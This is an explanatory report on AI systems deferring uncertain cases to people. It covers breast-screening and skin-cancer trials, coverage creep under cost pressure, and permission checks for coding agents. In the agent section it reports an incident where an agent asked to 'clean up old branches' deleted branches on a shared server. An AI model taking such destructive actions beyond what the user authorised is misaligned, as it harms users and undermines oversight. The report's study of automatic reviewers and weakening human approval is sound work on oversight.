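The MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of examinations in that group. The radiologists could see the score, partly so that they could be stricter or more lenient depending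 on how common cancer was at that score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after reading the images unaided.

The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and the number of readings from Hernström and colleagues:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
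|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Screen-detected cancers | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of healthy women it cleared. The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings.

The main test was a non-inferiority test, which checked that the rate of interval cancers with AI was no more than 20% higher than with the old method. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI design therefore passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

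The higher sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening (76 more), rather than from fewer interval cancers (11 fewer). Because the trial was randomised, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones found would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and the trial found no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer.

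The benefit may also have grown as the radiologists gained experience. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than double reading among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more by the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have grown used to the system and come to trust it more, although chance could explain the difference. The radiologists also continued to use their own judgment. The researchers told them to recall the 1% or so of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

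MASAI tested fewer readers, visible scores and marks on the images together, so it can't show what each contributed. The AI also closed no cases on its own. The results support replacing two readers with one reader and an AI system. In an announcement from The Lancet that ecancer republished, Gommers says the method still requires at least one radiologist.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, replaced one of the two radiologists with AI for every image. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, which was also within the trial's margin.

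### No reader for the low-risk images

Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, tested a design in which the AI closes some cases itself. Their trial, AITIC, included 31,301 women in Córdoba and applied two strategies to each woman's images. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, examinations that the AI scored from 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

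| | AI strategy | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations with no reader | 19,917 | 0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6%. The hypothesis in the trial's public registry entry, the Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, was that the strategy would be non-inferior for both cancer detection and recalls. The margin was 5%, according to OncoDaily's article of the same name as the paper. Detection was significantly better than with standard reading. Recalls did not meet the margin, as they rose by 14.8% and even the low end of the plausible range was 9.0%.

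Under the AI strategy, women could be recalled only if a radiologist had read their images. The AI support probably made radiologists more willing to recall women. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* reports that an earlier simulation using images from Córdoba forecast 16.7% fewer recalls for tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a series of image slices. In the trial, recalls for tomosynthesis stayed about the same. The simulation reused radiologists' stored decisions and followed a slightly different procedure, so it could not predict how AI support would change their behaviour.

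#### The cancers that parallel reading revealed

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. OncoDaily reports that the AI strategy alone found 54 of these and standard reading alone found 24. Eleven of those 24 were in women with low-risk scores. The AI strategy missed the other 13 even though two radiologists had read the images with AI support.

The 11 cancers were silent errors, found only because two radiologists were reading the same images for the other strategy. In routine use, those 11 women would have received a normal result. The screening programme would have recorded a 15% rise in detection, with no sign that any cancers had been missed. Those cancers would have turned up later, between screenings or at the next one.

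Eleven is also a minimum, since two radiologists reading without AI miss some cancers too. The trial could not use interval cancers to count the rest, because each woman went through both strategies, and a cancer that only one strategy found had already been detected and could not appear later. MASAI could compare interval cancers because each woman had only one kind of screening, but a radiologist read every image in that trial. Neither trial measured interval cancers in women whose images nobody had read.

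Because cancer is rare among these women, the share of cancers missed is much more informative than selective risk. The 11 errors were 5.6% of the cancers that standard reading found, but only 0.06% of the closed cases, or about one in 1,800. That selective risk looks negligible, but even a system that called every mammogram normal would have been wrong on only 0.8% of the women.

#### What a reader would have added

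*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by Transpara's maker ScreenPoint Medical, compares the 11 cancers missed with AI to the 54 missed without it. The comparison is unfair because the AI strategy missed 24 cancers in total. The AI strategy still did better, but the improvement came from AI support on the images people read, and leaving the rest unread by people only saved time.

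The company also reports that 91% of the 11 cancers, which means 10 of them, had been seen by just one of the two radiologists. This makes it possible to estimate what would have happened if people had kept reading the low-risk images. If each radiologist was equally likely to be the one who noticed, a single reader would have found about six of the 11:

| Readers for low-risk images | Total readings | Reduction in readings | Cancers found |
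|---|---|---|---|
| None (as in the trial) | 22,768 | 63.6% | 228 |
| One | 42,685 | 31.8% | about 234 |
| Two | 62,602 | 0% | 239 |

The last two rows are calculations, not trial results, and they assume that radiologists would read the low-risk images as they did without AI. On these figures, adding one reader would take about 3,300 readings to find each extra cancer, compared with 316 readings per cancer in standard screening. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably use that time elsewhere, but it would be accepting a known number of missed cancers.

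A person who reads an examination may also know things the image doesn't show. In the AI group of MASAI, about 15% of recalls were for symptoms women had reported. AITIC excluded women with signs or symptoms of breast cancer. A programme that left images unread by people would need another way to follow up on reported symptoms.

### Adding a safety net

Closing low-risk cases can only lose cancers, so some designs add a second check at the other end of the scale. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, call their version decision referral. It uses two thresholds:

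1. If the AI's score is below the lower threshold, the system classes the examination as normal.
2. If the score is between the thresholds, a radiologist decides without seeing the AI's assessment.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, a radiologist also reads the images unaided. If they find nothing suspicious, a warning appears and asks them to look again. This is the safety net.

The delay protects against anchoring, and the warning produces no false alarms on cases that the radiologist has already flagged.

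Leibig and colleagues simulated the method on past examinations from two German screening sites that supplied no training data. The table compares one radiologist working alone with the method at several pairs of thresholds. The first column gives the share of cancers that should score above the lower threshold, and the second gives the share of healthy cases that should score below the upper one.

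| Cancers above the lower threshold | Healthy cases below the upper threshold | Examinations correctly closed as normal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | – | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 44.5% | 89.6% | 94.0% |
| 97% | 98% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 95% | 99% | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 73.8% | 90.6% | 92.9% |

The researchers used the 97% and 98% pair as their main example. With that pair, the combined system did better than the radiologist on both measures, even though the AI did worse than the radiologist on both when it decided every case alone.

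In the last two rows, the system closes the same examinations and so misses the same cancers among them. Overall sensitivity differs by almost four points because a more active safety net finds more cancers in the remaining examinations. A programme could therefore close more cases, miss more cancers among them and still report better sensitivity than before. It would have to measure the closed cases separately to detect the additional missed cancers.

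The simulation included only cancers that double reading had found, so it could not count those both radiologists had missed. It also assumed that radiologists accept every "normal" label and every warning. But Leibig and colleagues intended the system to fill in a normal report for a radiologist to approve.

#### How radiologists used it

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a system of this kind in routine use. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, but two radiologists still read each of these.

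Radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" quickly. In the AI group, the median reading time was 16 seconds for these examinations, 30 seconds for those with no AI prediction and 99 seconds for those that set off the safety net. The software also offered a list of only the "normal" examinations, so that radiologists could read them one after another.

After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was about the same. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings from the safety net and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them. It is too early to tell how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were right, because that requires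 two to three years of follow-up.

The results for the "normal" examinations are less reassuring. Radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 such examinations in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the comparison group. At the comparison group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. Radiologists who spend 16 seconds on an image already tagged "normal" may overlook a cancer they would otherwise have seen. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and the same effect could extend to women with cancer.

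The study can't confirm this, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some looked at the tags first, read the "normal" examinations with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a "normal" image might also have switched software, and if it was cancer, it would have been counted in the comparison group.

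Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. This estimate counts only the cancers that radiologists found in those examinations. If the tags made radiologists less careful, leaving the examinations unread would miss more cancers, relative to careful reading, than the estimate suggests.

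### What each threshold would cost

In Bergan and colleagues' Norwegian data, the number of missed cancers depends on the threshold. They ran Transpara on 99,489 past examinations, which included 688 screen-detected cancers and 195 interval cancers. The study was a retrospective simulation, since two radiologists had already read every examination without AI.

| Scores closed without a reader | Reading removed | Screen-detected cancers missed | Examinations closed per cancer missed, since the row above |
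|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 55.4% | 15 (2.2%) | 3,677 |
| 1 to 7 | 70.8% | 21 (3.1%) | 2,550 |
| 1 to 8 | 79.4% | 42 (6.1%) | 405 |
| 1 to 9 | 89.5% | 71 (10.3%) | 349 |

Bergan and colleagues give the percentages for the first two rows, and the other figures follow from their counts. Raising the cutoff from 5 to 7 adds relatively few missed cancers. Raising it to 8 reduces reading by less than nine further percentage points but doubles the number of missed cancers.

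The simulation also understates how many cancers have low scores. Besides the 21 screen-detected cancers, 64 interval cancers came from examinations with scores of 1 to 7. Closing these examinations would not have left those women worse off, because two radiologists had already missed their cancers or the cancers were not yet visible. But it would remove any chance of a more careful reader finding such cancers.

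A threshold that works in one place may not work in another. At the Stavanger centre, 94.8% of screen-detected cancers had a score of 10, compared with 85.6% in Bergen. Closing cases with scores of 1 to 9 would have missed about 5% of screen-detected cancers in Stavanger and 14% in Bergen, although both centres were in the same national programme and used the same software. Stavanger had used a newer model of X-ray machine for part of the period, which may explain some of the difference.

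AITIC also did worse than the Norwegian figures would predict. Closing examinations with scores of 1 to 7 missed 5.6% of the cancers that standard reading found, compared with 3.1% in Norway. Only 11 cancers were missed, so the difference could be chance. It could also be due to the type of imaging, since nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations and the Norwegian study used only standard digital mammography. Researchers who tried Google's mammography system at 12 UK sites had to reset its threshold because the new images differed from the earlier ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

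### How much time it saves

All these reductions are measured in readings, not hours. Hovda and colleagues estimate that radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend only 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms. The median reading takes 25 seconds. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would free up about 3.3 full-time positions nationwide, out of roughly 71.

Extra recalls can easily cancel out the time the AI saves, because each one takes a radiologist about an hour. Hovda and colleagues calculate that a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would take more time than the AI saved.

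In AITIC, the AI strategy avoided 39,834 readings but led to around 220 extra recalls. By the same rough estimates, avoiding those readings would save about 660 hours, at a generous one minute each, and the extra recalls would use up about a third of that time. The strategy still saves time, but much less than 63.6% suggests, and the extra recalls are also a burden on the women recalled.

### Whether images can go unread

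As of March 2026, ScreenPoint Medical said that Transpara's US clearance and European certificate covered its use as an aid for doctors reading the images. Neither covered using it to rule out cancer without a reader. The AITIC strategy therefore went beyond the approved use of the system it tested, although two radiologists also read every woman's images as usual.

Hovda and colleagues think that, for now, European programmes can at most replace one of the two radiologists with AI. They base this on current guidelines, which recommend double reading, and on their understanding that the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee AI decisions in health care. They add that "overseen" still needs to be defined, and that the definition might eventually allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone. The Act's oversight rules do not yet apply to medical devices, so the guidelines and the terms of each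 product's certificate are the more immediate obstacles.

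## How the share of cases sent to people shrinks under cost pressure

In breast screening, guidelines and product certificates still require a person to read every image. Many organisations have no such rule, so whoever runs their deferral system can send people fewer cases by changing a threshold. Coverage creep is a gradual rise in the share of cases the model decides, driven by cost, without evidence that the model has improved enough to justify it.

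### What ten more points of coverage cost

In the invented example, a manager lowers the confidence threshold so that the model decides the 1,000 middling cases as well as the 8,000 easy ones. The model and the reviewers are exactly as good as before. The last column shows what would happen if the manager later gave the model the hard cases too.

| Per week | 80% coverage | 90% coverage | 100% coverage |
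|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by reviewers | 200 | 150 | 0 |
| Silent errors | 80 | 230 | 580 |
| Total errors | 280 | 380 | 580 |
| Cost of reviews | £20,000 | £10,000 | £0 |
| Cost of errors | £56,000 | £76,000 | £116,000 |
| Total cost | £76,000 | £86,000 | £116,000 |

At 90% coverage, the manager sees a saving of £10,000 a week and 50 fewer errors by reviewers. But the model makes 150 silent errors on the middling cases. The net increase of 100 errors does £20,000 of harm that no one sees directly. The system now makes more than the 360 errors people would make if they decided every case.

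The change can still look like a success, because having people decide every case would cost £172,000 a week, twice as much as the system at 90% coverage. A manager who compares the system with that old arrangement instead of with 80% coverage will see only a large saving.

Small steps are harder to spot. If the manager moves 100 middling cases at a time, each step saves £1,000 a week and adds about 15 silent errors. If one silent error in ten leads to a successful appeal, as in the earlier example, each step would add only one or two successful appeals a week.

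The first cuts to human review are also likely to do the least harm, because they affect the cases the model is surest about. A manager who finds no problem after three cuts may feel safe making a fourth, but the next cases are riskier. In the Norwegian mammography data, for instance, raising the cut-off from 7 to 8 doubled the number of missed cancers.

### Where the pressure comes from

An organisation sees reviewers' pay in its budget every month, while most of the harm from undetected errors falls on customers or patients. Hovda and colleagues warn that in breast screening, the costs of licences, IT work, local testing and continuing quality checks can offset the time that AI saves. An organisation that has already paid these costs can most easily recover them by having the system close more cases without human review.

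Long queues add to the pressure to send fewer cases to people. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that advises the NHS on new technologies, describes a backlog of 441,000 dermatology appointments. It also cites a 2021 report that counted 659 consultant dermatologists in England and 159 full-time vacancies. Lowering the confidence threshold shortens the queue at once, while hiring takes months. Lowering it isn't always a mistake, since waiting can also harm patients.

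Managers may prefer coverage as a performance target because the software can report it every day, whereas measuring selective risk takes an audit. A team with a coverage target but no error target can meet it by accepting less certain answers from the system.

Paying vendors by result can give them the same incentive. If a vendor earned £2 for each case its system resolved without a person, letting the system decide the middling cases would earn the vendor another £2,000 a week, regardless of how many answers were wrong.

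According to NICE, the company behind DERM, an AI system that checks skin lesions for cancer, charges £30 per referral, plus £17 if its own dermatologist reviews the case. The company therefore earns no bonus when the AI closes a case without human review, but the hospital saves money by dropping the review. Hospitals also get a discount for sharing biopsy results, which help the company measure accuracy. But patients whom the AI discharges are unlikely to have a biopsy, so the company learns little from these results about cancers the AI missed.

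Reviewers also look worse each time coverage increases, as they did when deferral began. Once the model takes over the middling cases, the reviewers' error rate rises from 10% to 15% and their average time per case from 4.5 to 6 minutes. The model is right on 97% of the cases it closes. A manager who compares this with the reviewers' 85% accuracy might give the model the hard cases as well, although it would get 35% of them wrong.

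### How to tell creep from an earned increase

Coverage can also rise because the model has improved. Suppose a new version is right on 96% of the middling cases, compared with 95% for people. Moving those cases to the model would cut errors from 280 to 270 a week and still save £10,000 in reviews.

Counting silent errors doesn't distinguish this from creep, because the count rises in both cases, to 120 with the new model and 230 with the old one. Average selective risk is a poor guide too, as it was in the CIFAR-10 results. It rises from 1% to 1.3% with the new model and 2.6% with the old one, so an organisation that limits it to 3% would accept both.

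Whether to raise coverage depends on the selective risk, or error rate, on only the cases the model newly decides. This is 4% with the new model and 15% with the old one. People are wrong on 5% of these cases, and at these prices a review is worthwhile only if it adds at least five percentage points of accuracy. Raising coverage therefore lowers the total cost only if the model is wrong on less than 10% of these cases. An organisation that wants no increase in errors would need a limit of 5%.

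The easiest time to run this test is before the change, while people still decide these cases. The model can answer them in the background, and the organisation can compare the two sets of answers. Reviewers' mistakes will inflate the model's apparent error rate. If these are yes-or-no cases and the mistakes are independent, the apparent rate will be 18.5% for the old model and 8.6% for the new one. A more reliable judge therefore needs to check a sample. After the change, reviewers no longer decide these cases, so the organisation has to pay for an audit to get the same evidence.

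The four histories below show who raised coverage and on what evidence. The harm is much harder to judge, because none of them includes figures for both coverage and silent errors over time after people stopped checking.

### Postal addresses

The US Postal Service (USPS) has deferred illegible addresses to people since 1994. When its computers can't read an address, they send an image to a remote encoding centre, where an operator types in the missing details. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016), USPS opened 55 centres within three years, and their workers processed 19 billion images in 1997.

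*Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (Mayer, 1999) reports that computers sorted 2% of hand-addressed mail in 1997 and about 53% by mid-1999. USPS chose a Lockheed Martin company to raise this to 80% by 2001. The contract, worth up to $153.8 million, included incentives for reading more than 75% of handwritten mail and for reducing errors. The error incentive discourages a contractor from accepting doubtful readings just to raise coverage.

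USPS closed centres as the computers improved. It shut 30 of the 55 between September 1999 and the end of 2001 and five more in 2002. By 2024, only one was left. USPS (2024) reports that more than 730 people there receive about 2.3 million images a day, roughly 4% of the daily average in 1997. The number fell partly because people sent fewer handwritten letters.

The Postal Service was open about wanting to cut costs. WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually* describes one upgrade whose main expected benefit was less typing by people. But the increase in automation still looks earned, because recognition improved before the centres closed and the contract rewarded accuracy. Misread addresses also have a good chance of being noticed, since somebody receives the wrong letter. Some doubt remains about the outcome because the figures cover read rates,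 savings and closures, but not how many letters went astray.

Closing the centres also made the change hard to reverse. They once employed about 32,000 people, according to NALC, the letter carriers' union. If the computers became less accurate, the one remaining centre could not take back all that work.

### Videos removed without review

YouTube suddenly raised its coverage in 2020, when the pandemic sent its human moderators home. It let software do some of their work and chose to risk removing too many videos rather than too few. The removal figures below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the appeal figures come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The last row is calculated from these figures.

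| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

Removals and appeals both roughly doubled, but successful appeals almost quadrupled. This suggests that the software was wrong more often on the cases that people would previously have reviewed. YouTube acknowledged that it had removed more videos that broke no rules.

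The total number of mistakes is unknown. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of removals, but this is a minimum because users appealed less than 3% of removals. If the other removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been about 5.7 million mistakes. The true number is probably far lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Appeals also can't be used to count the harmful videos that the software left up.

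YouTube later reversed the change, and human moderators went back to vetting potentially harmful videos, according to Search Engine Journal. YouTube had made the change because it was short of reviewers, not to save money, and it had warned users to expect more removals. A company that gradually raised coverage to cut costs would have less reason to warn anyone.

### Customer service at Klarna

Klarna, a payments company, launched a customer service chatbot in early 2024. Within a month, it was handling two-thirds of chats and doing as much work as 700 full-time staff, according to Fortune (2024). Klarna expected it to improve that year's profit by $40 million.

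As evidence of quality, Klarna reported that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and that conversations took two minutes instead of 11. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* quotes Klarna's claim that customers were as satisfied as with human agents. But repeat inquiries are an imperfect measure of errors, because a customer who gives up doesn't ask again. An average over all chats can also hide poor results on the harder ones.

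In 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality, Gizmodo reports. The company began hiring freelance customer service agents, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that it was still "very much" AI-first.

Klarna's reversal was smaller than YouTube's. The chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries, according to Customer Experience Dive, so Klarna changed who answered the rest more than it changed the share sent to people. Klarna also still cited the 25% drop in repeat issues, which did not reflect whatever had persuaded Siemiatkowski that quality had fallen.

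### Skin lesions in the NHS

The NHS has published much better data on DERM, a system made by Skin Analytics. Staff photograph the skin lesions of patients whose GPs suspect cancer, and DERM reports the most dangerous condition each lesion could plausibly be. If it labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway.

At first, a dermatologist working with the company checked each of these patients' cases within 48 hours and could overturn the discharge. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of the software under this arrangement at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk from July 2021 to October 2022. Some of the authors were company employees. The last two rows combine data from both hospitals.

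| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases DERM marked for discharge, Birmingham | 26.8% | 41.2% |
| Cases DERM marked for discharge, West Suffolk | 17.8% | 25.4% |
| Discharges the dermatologist overturned | 583 of 1,561 | 734 of 1,783 |
| Cancers found among the overturned cases | 12 | 0 |

The increase between versions seems justified by better performance. Version B recognised 70% to 73% of benign lesions, compared with 41% to 49% for the earlier version, and detected at least as large a share of the recorded cancers. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the evidence was good enough to stop the dermatologist's check for low-risk lesions.

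That conclusion is less secure. Even if the count of zero is right, the true rate could be as high as about one cancer in 600 cases. The count may also be too low. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary with the same title, note that the share of referrals with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. New software should not change how many patients have cancer. They suspect that some patients in the later group were still waiting for a biopsy or its result.

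A dermatologist can also have reasons other than cancer to overturn a discharge. Hospital dermatologists later discharged only 270 of the 734 patients whom the first dermatologist had held back under version B.

#### Removing the second reader

When the dermatologist's check ends, care changes most for the patients whom the dermatologist would have held back. In a pilot at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, DERM and a dermatologist together discharged 21% of patients. Skin Analytics estimated that this could rise to 38% without the dermatologist. The extra 17 percentage points would come from patients whom DERM had labelled benign but the dermatologist had declined to discharge, so the increase would not require a better model.

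In March 2025, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital (2025) announced that it was using DERM without the check. It later reported that this freed over 35% of dermatologist appointments for more urgent cases, though that figure does not measure missed cancers.

In May, NICE conditionally recommended DERM for three years while the NHS collects more evidence, and asked for a human review of patients with black or brown skin, for whom there is little data. NICE's draft had recommended more research first, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. NHS England advises hospitals to consider starting with a second reader and says they can stop "once there is local confidence" in how they use the system, but it gives no error rate for that decision. Thomas and colleagues had suggested a firmer rule that DERM first meet its sensitivity target for at least six months at two or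 more sites.

NICE's figures give a rough idea of what the second reader adds. If DERM alone detects 95% of cancers, a dermatologist's review could raise this to about 98%. About 6% of urgent referrals are skin cancer, so among 10,000 patients the review would find 18 more cancers. If DERM marked a third of the patients for discharge, checking them at £17 each would cost about £57,000, or £3,100 per extra cancer. The dermatologist would also send perhaps 1,300 patients on to hospital specialists, judging by the rate in the earlier study. An overstretched service might reasonably use those specialists elsewhere. In 2023/24, 120,000 people on this pathway waited more than 28 days to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out.

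More recent data suggests that the check still finds cancers. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed DERM's first three months at a hospital department in north-west England, from November 2024. Dermatologists reviewed 311 cases that DERM had assessed and sent 80 for an appointment. Four of these patients had cancers that DERM had labelled benign. Three were basal cell carcinomas and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, which NICE counts as high-risk. Without the check, all four would have been silent errors. Earnshaw and colleagues say removing the check may be premature, although DERM was more sensitive than the hospital's dermatologists on the biopsied lesions that both had assessed.

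The NHS is expanding autonomous use of DERM anyway. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the system will go live in all 18 NHS trusts in the South East from autumn 2026. Skin Analytics expects this to free 13,500 consultant hours a year, or about 27,000 appointments. In the company's own monitoring data, DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out skin cancer.

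If each of those appointments represents one discharged patient, that accuracy would mean about 135 missed cancers a year. Dermatologists would miss some of them too. In an analysis for NHS England, Edge Health found that DERM was right 99.8% of the time when it ruled out melanoma, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. DERM may therefore add far fewer than 135 missed cancers, or none. For coverage creep, the relevant figure is the number of cancers among the patients whom a second reader would have held back.

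## Software agents that ask a person about only some actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by using tools, for example to run commands or send messages. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read files, edit programs and test the results. Both can use a form of deferral in which they run routine actions immediately and ask the user to approve riskier ones first.

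Coverage here is the share of actions that run without a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what the agent can change. The other 720 needed permission to go outside it. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted users. Instead, a second AI agent reviewed the requests, approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Coverage was therefore 99.97%, compared with 92.8% under manual approval.

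### How actions differ from separate cases

Chow's rule gives every error the same cost, but an agent's mistakes range from a misnamed file to a deleted database. If q is the chance that an action is wrong, C the damage if it is, and c the cost of interrupting the user, the agent should ask when

q × C > c

Suppose interrupting a person costs £1. Reformatting a file has a 5% chance of going wrong and would cost £2 to fix, so the expected damage is 10p and the agent should go ahead without asking. Deleting a customer table has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong but could cost £50,000. The expected damage is £50, so the agent should ask, even though it is much more confident about the deletion.

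Developers mostly sort actions by type. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Tools that can only read or search run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because users can review them later through version control. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to a classifier that allows or blocks it.

The classifier also has to judge whether the user authorised the action, which is separate from whether the agent carried it out correctly. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

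Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person has to check irreversible actions before the agent takes them, but can still fix a bad edit afterwards.

Actions also build on each other. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. Agents correct some of their own mistakes, but an early wrong assumption can spoil everything that follows. A command may look harmless because the danger lies in an earlier step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of problems with agents and users' files, gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

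This makes it harder to test a deferral rule on stored data. If the rule blocks an agent's tenth action, the eleventh will be different, so old records can't show how the rest of the task would have gone.

### How much people let agents do

Claude Code users let the agent do more as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

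Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This interpretation is plausible, but the pattern doesn't show that users step in before harmful actions. When people interrupted, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

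The agent can also stop by itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of its stops were to get approval for an action. An agent's own questions are therefore a poor substitute for a permission check, since the agent can be confident about an action that the user would refuse.

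Among customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A deferral rule based on difficulty would involve people more often on the complex tasks. The percentages are rough, because Claude classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement.

### Approval by habit

Anthropic's first account of auto mode reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are safe. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99% of the requests it checked.

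In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

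The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions. Still, the gap is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

People were also of little use as a backup. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers refused just six of those.

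Developers describe similar habits in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which combined 18 interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners. About a third of those surveyed said they had become less careful with approval prompts over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still approve some of its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions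 this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents.

The design of the prompt may matter more. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to let through four of the riskier types of action. Most prompts show a command instead of its effects. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of those 105, and uninformative prompts to 31.

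### What the automatic checks miss

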